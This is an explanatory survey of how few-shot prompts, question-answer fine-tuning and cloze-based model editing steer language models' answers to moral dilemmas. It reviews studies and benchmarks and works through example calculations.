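# Steering language models toward moral answers with few-shot prompts, question-answer fine-tuning and cloze-style knowledge bases

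## What does it mean to steer a language model toward a moral answer?

A large language model is a program that produces text, and people now ask it moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or tell a white lie. Steering a model means changing which answers it tends to give. There are three common ways to do this for moral questions: putting worked examples in the model's input, training it further on chosen questions and answers, or treating its completions of unfinished sentences as a knowledge base of moral associations and editing individual entries. Much of the founding work appeared between 2019 and 2023 and used models that are now long outdated, but researchers still use all three methods.

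### From next-word probabilities to answers

Each method works on the probability that a model assigns to each possible continuation of a text. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model receives enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that fix its behaviour) so that each actual next token becomes more probable given the tokens before it. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, write the quantity that training pushes upward as

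$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens that the model can use, and $\Theta$ stands for the weights.

Software generates text by drawing one token from the resulting probabilities, adding it to the text so far and repeating. After "Lying to your parents is", a model might give "wrong" a probability of 0.3 and "hard" a probability of 0.05 (the figures are invented). These probabilities come from training, not from a separate set of moral rules. Steering moves probability from some continuations to others.

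A model at this stage is a base model, which continues text. Given a dilemma that ends in a question, it may well add another twist to the story instead of answering, because plenty of text on the web does that. To make an instruction-tuned model, such as a chat assistant, developers train the base model further on requests paired with good replies. They usually then train it on comparisons in which people or other models marked one reply as better than another.

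The evidence so far suggests that most of a model's moral structure exists before this later training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions across 14 models. The base versions already had internal structure that matched human-labelled moral language, and later training selectively rearranged it. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined attention heads, small parallel units inside a model, as they processed sentences containing "is morally". The pattern of which heads mattered most changed little with tuning, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

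Instruction tuning can still change a model's answers. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested how models weigh a cultural norm against a person's own preference, and found that instruction tuning moved Llama models toward the preference but DeepSeek and Mistral models toward the norm. An experiment's results can therefore depend a good deal on which version of a model it used, even if the versions have similar underlying associations.

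### One dilemma in three forms

*Geometry of Values* (Agarwal and Choudhury, 2026) uses a dataset of two-option dilemmas. In one, a teenager finds out that a younger sibling keeps lying about having done their homework. The sibling's grades are slipping, and the sibling admits to struggling and being afraid of getting into trouble. The teenager can tell the parents, or keep the secret and give the sibling a chance to improve.

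Few-shot prompting places a few demonstrations, questions with their answers, in front of the new question. A prompt with two demonstrations might run:

> A nurse sees that a colleague has signed for a check she never made. Should the nurse tell the supervisor or leave it to the colleague? The nurse should tell the supervisor. A boy knows which of his friends broke a neighbour's window. Should the boy tell the neighbour or leave it to the friend? The boy should tell the neighbour. A teenager learns that a struggling younger sibling lies about finishing homework. Should the teenager tell the parents or keep the secret?

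In both demonstrations, the answer is short, repeats one of the options, and favors disclosure. That should make "Tell the parents" a more probable continuation. Both answers also repeat the option listed first, so a model may pick up that unintended pattern instead of the moral one. The demonstrations don't change the model's weights, so their effect disappears when they are removed from the prompt.

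Question-answer fine-tuning turns the same case into a training pair, with the story and question as input and "Tell the parents" as the target. For each pair, the training algorithm computes how probable the model makes the target and changes the weights slightly to raise that probability. After training, the model shows the new tendency without any demonstrations in the prompt. Many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a 2,000 by 2,000 weight matrix, which has 4 million numbers, a rank-4 addition needs only 16,000. A single pair doesn't establish which rule the model should learn, since "honesty before autonomy" and "always involve the parents" both fit the homework case. Only further, varied pairs can distinguish the two.

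A cloze prompt is a sentence with a blank, such as "Telling your parents that your sibling lied is ___". The researcher looks at the probabilities the model gives to words such as "right" and "disloyal". Some models, such as BERT (2018), learn by filling in hidden tokens from the words on both sides, so the blank can go anywhere. A model that works from left to right needs the blank at the end.

Model editing changes the model itself, whereas reading its prediction for the blank does not. An edit aims to make a different word the top prediction for this sentence while leaving unrelated completions alone. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) divides each edit into an action, a verb phrase and a judgement, such as "confessing to a mistake", "demonstrates" and "accountability", and replaces the judgement, here with "self-incrimination". It calls an edit reliable if the new judgement becomes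 the model's top prediction. In this format, the homework case could become "Telling parents about a sibling's lie demonstrates honesty", with "disloyalty" as the replacement for "honesty".

The cloze version leaves out much of the dilemma, including the sibling's struggles and fear and the alternative of keeping quiet. Only a one-word appraisal of an act remains, and a model could complete the sentence with "honesty" and still recommend keeping the secret. The methods also overlap. In-context knowledge editing, one of the editing techniques that Ripa and Davies tried, leaves the weights unchanged and works through demonstrations in the prompt.

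### Three different aims

Suppose steering changes the model's answer to "Tell the parents". Whether that counts as success depends on the goal of the person steering it.

One aim is to predict what people would say. This can be tested by checking whether the model's answers match those of a specified group of people on questions left out of its training. A model can do very well on this test while reproducing a prejudice. The choice of group also matters, since parents and teenagers might answer the homework question quite differently. Delphi, for example, was trained on 1.75 million human moral judgements. As van Duijn and colleagues recount, critics objected that its makers presented it as a future source of moral judgement, when it represented the views of mostly US-based, educated crowd workers.

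Another aim is to follow a stated value stance, which Agarwal and Choudhury define as a partial ordering over ethical principles. The teenager should tell if the stance ranks honesty above autonomy, and keep the secret if it ranks autonomy higher. Steering succeeds if the model chooses the option that fits the stance in new dilemmas, and switches when someone reverses the stance. Without a stance, on their account, neither option is correct. Someone still has to decide which value each option represents. The homework story mentions being fair to the sibling, but the dataset labels the case as honesty against autonomy, and any accuracy score depends on that decision.

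The remaining aim, giving the right answer, is the hardest to check because there is no agreed answer key. Near-unanimity among people is some evidence that an answer is right, though large majorities have been wrong before. Otherwise the evidence has to come from the model's reasoning. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) assesses whether a model can identify morally relevant facts, turn them into considerations, weigh these, and recommend an action that fits the weighing. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether a model recognises that it lacks information. In the homework case, it would help to know whether the parents are likely to punish or to help.

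Plausible reasons can also mislead. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Even a stable verdict isn't necessarily right, since a model could recommend telling the parents however the options are ordered and still be wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) separates tests of whether a verdict survives reordering the options from tests of whether it withstands the user's slant on the story.

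In practice, these aims can lead to different answers. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a person who witnesses a crime, and varies the severity of the crime and how close the witness is to the offender, from a stranger to a family member. It asked six models whether reporting the crime is right, whether people do report it, and whether the models themselves would. The median share of answers in favour of reporting was above 0.9 for every model when the question was whether reporting is right. The shares were much lower, and varied widely with the circumstances, when the question was what people do. The models' answers about their own conduct stayed close to their answers about what is right.

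In one example, the offender is a best friend who is burgling a house. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend is right but that people do not do it. The study treats these predictions only as model output, so it cannot show that they are accurate. It does show that a small change in the question, from what is right to what people do, can reverse the answer about the same scenario. Training labels that record what people do are therefore poor material for teaching a model what people think is right.

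### Clear-cut and contested questions

How much the aims differ depends on the question. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023) introduces MoralChoice, a survey of 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, each offering two actions. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In a high-ambiguity one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. Most of the 28 models tested chose the commonsense action in the low-ambiguity cases and were uncertain in the high-ambiguity ones, though some showed a clear preference even there.

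A question is clear-cut if nearly everyone asked gives the same answer, and contested if informed people disagree about it. A single story can raise both kinds of question. It is close to clear-cut that the sibling shouldn't lie about homework, but what the teenager should do about the lie is contested.

On clear-cut questions, the predicted answer, the answer that most stances require and the right answer will usually be the same, so we can't tell from a good score which of them a method has taught. A good score may not reflect much steering either, because most models in the 2023 survey already gave the commonsense answer. Contested questions separate these aims, but answers to them are harder to measure. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reused the MoralChoice scenarios and found that answers were much less consistent across question types on the high-ambiguity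 scenarios than on the low-ambiguity ones.

### How researchers score the answers

The simplest measure is agreement with a label, usually the majority verdict of annotators. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday social rules. The label for "people lying" is "bad", so GPT-5's judgment that the action is morally wrong counts as correct. This measure suits clear-cut questions, but on contested ones the majority label is the same whether 51 or 99 per cent of annotators chose it.

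In a forced choice the model must pick one of two options. Models produce strings of text, however, and "Tell them", "A" and "The parents should know" may all express the same choice. Scherrer and colleagues therefore define the action likelihood as the total probability of all the strings that express a given action:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the scenario with its options, $a$ is an action, and $c(a)$ is the set of strings that amount to choosing it. There are too many such strings to list, so the researchers sample repeated answers from the model and count how many choose each action. They do this for six forms of each question (three templates, each with the options in both orders) and average the results.

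The average can hide the effect of option order. If a model chooses "tell the parents" 90 per cent of the time when that option comes first and 30 per cent when it comes second, the mean of 60 per cent looks like a mild preference, but the choice depends mostly on position. For this reason, Scherrer and colleagues report consistency across question forms alongside uncertainty. Agarwal and Choudhury found that two small Llama-3.2 models, before any fine-tuning, mostly picked whichever option came first.

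A model answering in free text can give reasons, which someone then has to judge. Human raters can score the answers directly, but their scores reflect their impressions. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Dillion and colleagues in which a model rivalled an expert ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise. The alternative is a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. On 100 dilemmas, free-text answers from three frontier models earned 68 to 72 per cent of the available marks under rubrics written by philosophers. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same models to write rubrics, the models' rubrics covered 84 to 89 per cent of the content in the philosophers' rubrics.

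They conclude that earlier tests underrated the models. That seems right about the models' knowledge of the considerations. But a model with only 3 billion parameters (its trained weights) scored 81 per cent on the rubric-writing task, so the task does little to distinguish strong models from weak ones. Listing considerations is also easier than weighing them, a difference they acknowledge.

Lastly, one can compare a model's answers with the spread of human answers. van Duijn and colleagues describe repeats of the Moral Machine experiment, a large international survey about dilemmas facing self-driving cars. In these repeats, larger models matched people's aggregate preferences but gave almost deterministic answers, while human responses were more graded.

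## How do examples in the prompt change a model's moral answers?

The demonstrations about the nurse and the broken window change what the model computes from P(answer | question), the probability of an answer given the question, to P(answer | demonstrations, question). Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model's weights stay the same.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers a reason why two stories about other people can affect a model's answer to a third. Documents tend to be consistent. A strict advice columnist, for example, is usually still strict three letters later, so a model predicts text better if it can infer early on what kind of document it is continuing. Xie and colleagues argue that few-shot prompting relies on the same ability. To test this, they trained two types of neural network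 on a small artificial dataset with this sort of consistency, and both could then learn from examples in a prompt. In a moral prompt, the model needs to infer roughly what kind of person is answering.

### A toy calculation

Suppose a model has met only two kinds of answerer (all the figures here are invented). A strict answerer gives the lenient answer to 20 per cent of moral questions, and a lenient answerer gives it to 80 per cent. Strict ones are more common in the training text, so the model starts with a probability of 0.7 for strict and 0.3 for lenient. Before any demonstrations, the probability of a lenient answer is

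$$0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.38$$

Now put two demonstrations in the prompt, both with lenient answers. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance that this answerer would have given both answers. That comes to 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.028 for the strict answerer and 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.192 for the lenient one. Dividing each by their sum, 0.22, gives new probabilities of about 0.13 and 0.87. The chance of a lenient answer to the next question is now

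$$0.127 \times 0.2 + 0.873 \times 0.8 \approx 0.72$$

In general, with $D$ for the demonstrations, $q$ for the new question, $a$ for its answer and $c$ for a kind of answerer,

$$P(a \mid D, q) = \sum_c P(a \mid q, c)\, P(c \mid D)$$

provided that the new question is not itself a clue to who is answering.

A single lenient demonstration would have raised the figure to 0.58. No number of them could raise it above 0.8, because even the lenient answerer gives a strict answer a fifth of the time. One lenient and one strict demonstration cancel out and leave it at 0.38. It takes more evidence to favor a rarer type of answerer. If the lenient type had started with a probability of 0.01, it would still be the less likely of the two after three lenient demonstrations and would become the more likely only after the fourth.

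This last point implies an S-shaped curve, in which extra demonstrations do little at first, then a lot, then little again. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found such curves in real models. Their prompts held up to 128 yes-or-no questions, answered as a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist (someone who thinks nothing is really right or wrong) would answer them. They fitted a Bayesian formula to the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The formula was much like the one above, except that each demonstration counted for less than the one before. On held-out data, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

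The fit is very close, but a formula can predict a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises another possibility, that a model uses only the most probable hypothesis. In the toy case, the chance of a lenient answer would then jump straight from 0.2 to 0.8 at the first lenient demonstration. A small change to the prompt could therefore have no effect or reverse the answer.

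### Naming the answerer outright

If demonstrations work as clues to who is answering, stating that identity directly in the prompt should also work. Simmons (2022) tried this in *Moral Mimicry* with the words "liberal" and "conservative". The study uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to the theory, American liberals appeal mostly to care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly.

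Simmons gave four models 12,000 prompts, each with a scenario, a political identity and a statement that the act was moral or immoral, and counted the moral vocabulary in the models' justifications. Three word lists, five moral foundations and four models gave 60 comparisons. Of these, 49 went in the direction that moral foundations theory predicts, and the other 11 were off by less than one percentage point. The tendency was generally stronger in larger models. Because the prompts had already fixed the verdict, this is evidence that a political identity changes the reasons a model gives, but it doesn't show whether the identity would also change the verdict.

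In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) also tested how prompts affect a decision. They searched for prompts that made a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, score as high as possible on one moral foundation in a standard questionnaire, and then asked the model to donate to a children's charity. It gave 39 per cent less after the prompt that stressed harm than after the one that stressed loyalty, although concern about harm might be expected to make it more generous. A prompt can evidently shift behaviour in a direction that its wording doesn't suggest, so it needs testing on the relevant decision as well as on a questionnaire.

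### Do the answers in the demonstrations matter?

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, cast doubt on the toy calculation's premise that all the evidence comes from the answers. They tested six models, each with two ways of computing its predictions, on up to 26 datasets that included hate speech detection. When they replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations (16 per prompt by default) with random ones, performance mostly fell by 0 to 5 percentage points. In a follow-up on two of the models, demonstrations with only wrong labels still led to better performance than no demonstrations.

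Other parts of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels directly. These models seem to have learned from the demonstrations what sort of text to expect and which answers were available. They could already match answers to texts fairly well.

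A year later, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels consistently, so that every positive film review was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". They scored the models against the original labels, so a score well below 50 per cent shows that a model followed the flipped ones. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the scores of the original GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance.

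These two results can be reconciled. Random labels don't suggest any particular kind of answerer, and in the toy case they would tend to cancel out. Consistently flipped labels suggest an answerer who swaps the labels' meanings, and only the larger models picked up on this pattern. The two models that Min and colleagues tested with entirely wrong labels had 6 billion parameters or fewer, so they were probably too small to show the effect.

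Size may not be the only factor, because two papers from 2025 disagree about small models. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) swapped labels such as "hate" and "non-hate" and found that every model it tested learned the swap from the prompt, including some with little more than a billion parameters. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models can't flip their labels. On two sets of film reviews, the models gave the flipped label about 52 per cent of the time, roughly the same as guessing. It also reports that no answer matched both the true label and the flipped one, but this isn't evidence for its conclusion, because no answer could match both when there are only two labels.

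Fine-tuning seems to work better than examples in the prompt for going against a model's habits. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, but swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". The model did very badly with examples alone and much better with fine-tuning, especially when the two were combined.

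None of these experiments used moral dilemmas. A demonstration that contradicts a model's usual moral answer resembles a flipped label in some ways. But many people sincerely give the contrary answer to a contested question, and the model will have read many such answers, whereas nobody sincerely calls a glowing review negative. Demonstrations should therefore change answers to contested moral questions more easily than the flipped-label results suggest, and answers to clear-cut questions should be the hardest to change.

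### Order and balance

The order of the demonstrations affects real models' answers, although it makes no difference in the toy calculation, where multiplication gives the same product in any order. *Order Matters* (2025) recounts an earlier finding that GPT-3's accuracy could vary by tens of percentage points when only the order changed. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites swings of about 15 points either way on reasoning tasks. *OptiSeq* (2025) found that the best order depends on both the examples and the model, so it is sensible to try several orders and report the spread of results.

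The proportion of each answer among the examples also affects the model's answers. Min and colleagues found that random labels did even less harm when they drew them in the dataset's true proportions, so a model apparently picks up how common each answer is. If every demonstration in a moral prompt asks "Is it OK to…?" and answers "yes", the model may learn to be lenient or just to say "yes". Bigelow and colleagues guarded against this by using questions for which "yes" fitted the persona half the time and "no" the other half. Abdulhai and colleagues included one example rating in their questionnaire prompt and tried every possible rating in turn.

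*Consistency Is Not Validity* provides the most direct recent evidence on moral questions. It tested an instruction-tuned Gemma-4 model, with about 4 billion effective parameters, with and without four demonstrations in the prompt. Without them, reversing the order of the two options changed the model's verdict in 14.3 per cent of the high-ambiguity MoralChoice scenarios. This fell to 2.1 per cent with demonstrations chosen for the purpose and to 4.3 per cent with arbitrary ones. The small difference fits the view of Min and colleagues that much of the benefit of demonstrations has little to do with the content of their answers.

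The content of the demonstrations did matter for moral sycophancy, which here means siding with the narrator, whichever party tells the story. The rate was 45.3 per cent without demonstrations, 26.8 per cent with the chosen ones and 48.8 per cent with arbitrary ones. But the chosen demonstrations also had drawbacks. The model called 32 of 587 low-ambiguity scenarios irresolvable, up from 5, and accepted the user's framing of a problem in 29.0 per cent of advice posts, up from 5.2 per cent. The framing figures are less reliable because the model scored its own answers, and a larger model used as a second judge flagged framing at very different rates. Even so, checking only the effect of option order would have made the four chosen demonstrations look like a clear improvement.

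### AiSocrates: demonstrations combined with principles

The demonstrations described so far steer the model toward one verdict. In *Towards Answering Open-ended Ethical Quandary Questions*, Bang, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead wanted a model to set out several sides of a problem. Their system, AiSocrates, responded to letters to the Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which philosophers answer readers' moral questions.

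It begins by collecting principles that might apply to a letter. It retrieves the ten most relevant of about 300,000 rules of thumb in two existing datasets, has language models generate more, and adds a handwritten set from Western and Eastern ethical theories. Scoring programs then rank these by similarity to the letter, discard those below a threshold, and send up to three to the next step.

Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a model with 178 billion parameters, writes the answers. Its prompt contains the new letter, the first principle and two demonstrations, and the model writes a passage based on that principle. If there is a second or third principle, the system adds it to the prompt along with the passage just written, and the model continues. The system then joins the passages to form the answer.

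In one letter from the early months of Covid-19, a reader asked whether they could tell a housemate to quarantine elsewhere after a holiday in Spain. The first principle the system selected was about informing the housemate of the risk to others. The second was that you shouldn't hang out with friends who have the flu, which is similar in topic but doesn't help much with the reader's problem. Ranking principles by similarity will often produce matches like the second one.

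Human annotators compared AiSocrates' answers to 130 letters with the columnist's, without knowing which was which. They judged that 62.31 per cent of the AiSocrates answers offered several perspectives. This was 4.61 percentage points lower than the columnist's result, a difference of six letters that was not statistically significant. They found sound reasoning in 64.61 per cent of the AiSocrates answers, but judged only 43.07 per cent coherent. The answers tended to start from the principle and then stray from it, and longer answers strayed further.

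The result for perspectives is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that writes one passage per principle and joins them with phrases like "From a different perspective" will produce several perspectives almost by construction. Making them relevant to the letter is harder. The experiment also had no version without demonstrations or without principles, so it can't show how much either contributed. A separate check, in which people chose the principles, is more informative about steering. The answers to the same letter usually changed with the principle, in the expected direction.

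### Stating the principle instead of showing it

Examples in a prompt, like training pairs, can fit more than one rule, so the model has to infer which rule is meant. Stating the principle removes that ambiguity, but the model still has to determine how it applies.

Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, tested how well models do this. They put an ethical policy in the prompt, meaning a ranking of moral principles much like the value stance described earlier. An output is ethically consistent, by their definition, if and only if it is a valid response to the input, for the given task, under the given policy. They write this as

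$$x \wedge \pi \wedge \tau \vdash_e y$$

where $x$ is the input, $\pi$ the policy, $\tau$ the task and $y$ the output. The definition doesn't ask whether the policy is a good one. If the policy is too vague to settle the case, the model should say that it can't decide.

In one of the four dilemmas, Monica has done most of the work on a research paper, but her friend Aisha, who fell ill during the project, asks to be first author because her PhD application may depend on it. The most abstract policy puts loyalty above impartiality. A more specific one puts loyalty towards a friend above professional impartiality, and the most specific names Aisha and the norms of scientific publishing. Each policy also appeared in reverse. Using all six orders of the three possible answers brought the total to 432 prompts per model.

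GPT-4 gave the answer that the researchers considered correct 93.29 per cent of the time. GPT-3, the only base model of the five, did so 53.24 per cent of the time, close to chance, and mostly gave the same answer regardless of the policy. Abstract policies were harder to apply. On policies about consequences, text-davinci-003's accuracy fell from 93.75 per cent with the most specific version to 60.42 per cent with the most abstract.

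The answer key deserves some caution, because five human annotators each agreed with it on only 45 to 51 of the 72 combinations of dilemma and policy. A model's defaults can also override a stated ranking, just as they can override a flipped label. In one dilemma, Rajesh can get housing near his work only by deceiving neighbours whose cultural beliefs conflict with his way of life. GPT-4 was told to put compassion for those beliefs first, but it still said that he should take the housing.

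### Guiding the reasoning

A prompt can also give the model a series of questions to work through, without examples or principles. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to predict when people think it is all right to break a rule. Its dataset, MoralExceptQA, contains 148 short scenarios about three rules: don't cut in line, don't interfere with other people's property, and an invented ban on "cannonballing" into a summer camp's pool. Each scenario is labelled with the majority view of the US residents surveyed. For example, 88 per cent would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go to the front of the line, but only 5 per cent would make an exception for someone whose flight leaves in three hours.

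The method, MoralCoT, is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, first answers questions about whether the act breaks a rule, what the rule is for, who would be worse off, who would be better off, and whether the benefits outweigh the costs. Each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next question, and the last question is whether the act is OK.

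The results in the table are percentages. F1 combines how completely and how precisely a system identifies the permissible and the impermissible cases. Delphi++ is Delphi trained on 200,000 additional situations. The last column is the share of a system's errors in which it wrongly applied the rule, so 50 would mean the two kinds of error were equally common.

| System | F1 | Accuracy | Errors from insisting on the rule |
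|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 45.99 | 60.81 | 100.00 |
| Delphi | 48.51 | 61.26 | 97.70 |
| Random guessing | 49.37 | 48.82 | 40.08 |
| GPT-3 | 52.32 | 58.95 | 80.67 |
| InstructGPT | 53.94 | 64.36 | 98.52 |
| Delphi++ | 58.27 | 62.16 | 76.79 |
| MoralCoT | 64.47 | 66.05 | 66.96 |

MoralCoT's F1 is 10.53 points above plain InstructGPT's and 6.2 above that of Delphi++, the best of the other systems. Its accuracy is less than 2 points above InstructGPT's. The main change was in the kind of mistake. InstructGPT almost always upheld the rule, and MoralCoT's questions led it to allow exceptions more often. Nearly all of the gain came from the scenarios about lines, where F1 rose from 42.40 to 62.10. F1 barely changed on the scenarios about property.

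There is also reason to doubt that the model was reasoning in the way the questions suggest. The purpose of the rule is central to the theory of moral judgement behind the method, but Jin and colleagues found that the model's intermediate answers about it were 40.17 per cent accurate, compared with 37.34 per cent for random guessing. The questions may have helped simply by drawing attention to costs and benefits that InstructGPT would otherwise have missed. Although MoralCoT predicted the majority verdict better than InstructGPT did, its probabilities matched the actual split of human opinion less well, with a cross-entropy (a measure of mismatch) of 3.20 against 1.59.

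### Why instruction-tuned models may need examples less

A base model needs some sign that the text is a series of questions with short answers, and demonstrations provide it. If Min and colleagues are right, this is a large part of what demonstrations do. An instruction-tuned model already answers questions, and one sentence can specify which answers are allowed. It can also use a stated policy, as GPT-4 did without demonstrations and GPT-3 mostly failed to do. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, since GPT-4 is also newer and more capable.

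Demonstrations may also influence a tuned model less when they go against its defaults. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning. With all the demonstration labels flipped, one PaLM model's score fell as low as 31 per cent, so it was largely following the demonstrations. No Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. In terms of the toy case, tuning had moved most of the starting probability to one kind of answerer, so the same evidence had less effect.

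Developers can undo some of this. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels, which forces a model to learn from the prompt what each label means. This training restored the ability to follow flipped labels on some datasets. Not every instruction-tuned model loses that ability, since text-davinci-002 was instruction-tuned and followed flipped labels readily. The Gemma results from 2026 also show that four well-chosen demonstrations can change a tuned model's moral answers a good deal. For a current chat model, it makes sense to state the principle first and add demonstrations where the wording leaves doubt about how to apply it.

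## What can a small set of curated question-answer pairs do?

Demonstrations affect a model only while they are in the prompt, whereas question-answer fine-tuning, usually called supervised fine-tuning, makes a lasting change to the model. PALMS, the best-known early experiment on value-laden questions, used only 80 question-answer pairs, while Delphi was trained on 1.75 million judgements.

### How training on one answer affects others

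For a question $q$ and a chosen answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(q, a) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}; \Theta)$$

This loss is the pretraining quantity with a minus sign, summed only over the answer, with the question as context. Each training step changes the weights $\Theta$ slightly to lower the loss. If the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.3, the loss is about 1.2, and at 0.9 it is about 0.1.

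All questions pass through the same weights, so an update for one also changes the answers to others. Ren and Sutherland derived a formula for the size of this effect, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses in work on models that refuse harmless requests. For questions with two possible answers, it simplifies to

$$\Delta z(q') \approx \eta \, (1 - p(q)) \, K(q', q)$$

Here $p(q)$ is the probability of the taught answer to the training question, $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of each step), and $\Delta z(q')$ is the change in the log-odds of the matching answer to another question, $q'$. $K(q', q)$ is large if the same small changes to the weights push both answers the same way, and zero if a training step on one question leaves the answer to the other unchanged.

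Suppose that "Tell the parents" in the homework dilemma and "Tell the neighbour" in the broken-window dilemma both start at 0.3, and that $\eta K$ is 0.5 for the homework question with itself and 0.2 between the two questions (the figures are invented). One update on the homework pair raises the homework answer to 0.38 and the window answer to 0.33. Now suppose that ten different pairs all favour disclosure, and that each is as closely related to the others and to the window question as the homework pair is. Training once on each of the ten, without training on the window question itself, would raise the window answer to about 0.57.

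If half of the pairs favoured secrecy, the pairs' effects on the model would mostly cancel out. Whatever the pairs have in common generalises most widely. That may be a value, but it may also be their length, their tone or the phrase "it depends".

The formula describes a single prediction, but a long answer requires one for each token, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies it only to the first token. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that $K$ stayed fairly stable while a network learned to recognise handwritten digits, but warns that extending the analysis to language models is not straightforward.

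$K$ can also differ from a reader's judgement of similarity. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on one value at a time, using values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For supervised fine-tuning, they started from 5,000 synthetic prompts per value. They measured how much of the gap to full agreement each model closed on the other values, so a rise from 60 to 80 per cent agreement with a value would score 0.5.

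The similarity between two values' written descriptions correlated at only 0.05 with these spillovers. The best measures taken from inside the models, as they processed answers for and against a value, reached 0.45. A developer can hardly tell from a list of values which others will shift when the model learns one of them. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) argues that moral training carries over to new cases only if the model represents them much as it represents the training cases.

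### What LoRA changes

LoRA keeps the same loss but restricts which changes to the weights are available to lower it. Where a layer would normally multiply its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_0$, it now computes

$$y = W_0 x + BAx$$

$A$ and $B$ are the small added matrices that training adjusts. If $W_0$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, $A$ is $r$ by $d$ and $B$ is $k$ by $r$, where the rank $r$ is small. As *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, $A$ usually starts with small random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so the model at first gives the same answers as before. After training, software can add $BA$ to $W_0$, so the model runs no slower than the original. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for GPT-3.

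Such a small addition may be enough to change a model's values because fine-tuning data contain much less information than the full weights can hold, as Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* points out. Hugging Face's guide to that work, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, summarises its finding that, with the right settings, LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning with about 67 per cent of the compute. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), which covers more than 1,000 fine-tuned models, found that the two methods moved models along nearly the same path. Full fine-tuning had a small advantage on knowledge-heavy tasks, and LoRA had a small advantage on open-ended questions.

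LoRA and full fine-tuning don't produce the same model, though. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that their weight matrices have very different structure. Models that score equally on one set of moral questions may therefore behave differently on others.

### The PALMS procedure

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) describe a seven-step procedure that they tried on GPT-3 while working at OpenAI. They first chose topics and grouped them into the eight categories in the table below, then wrote a position statement for each category. On human characteristics, for example, the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and likeability and treat both as subjective. On health, it should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment.

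The third step was to write the questions. Seventy of the 80 dealt with broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, including one on why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other 10, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted categories in which the model had done badly at first.

For each of these 10 questions, Solaiman and Dennison drafted an outline of the answer. Their outline for the beauty question said that beauty is subjective and that people differ in the qualities they prefer. A professional writer then wrote the full answer, which begins, "The attractiveness of a person is a highly subjective measure." It then describes differences between cultures and generations, and between people who care most about facial features, personality or body shape. The training data contained the question and this answer but not the outline.

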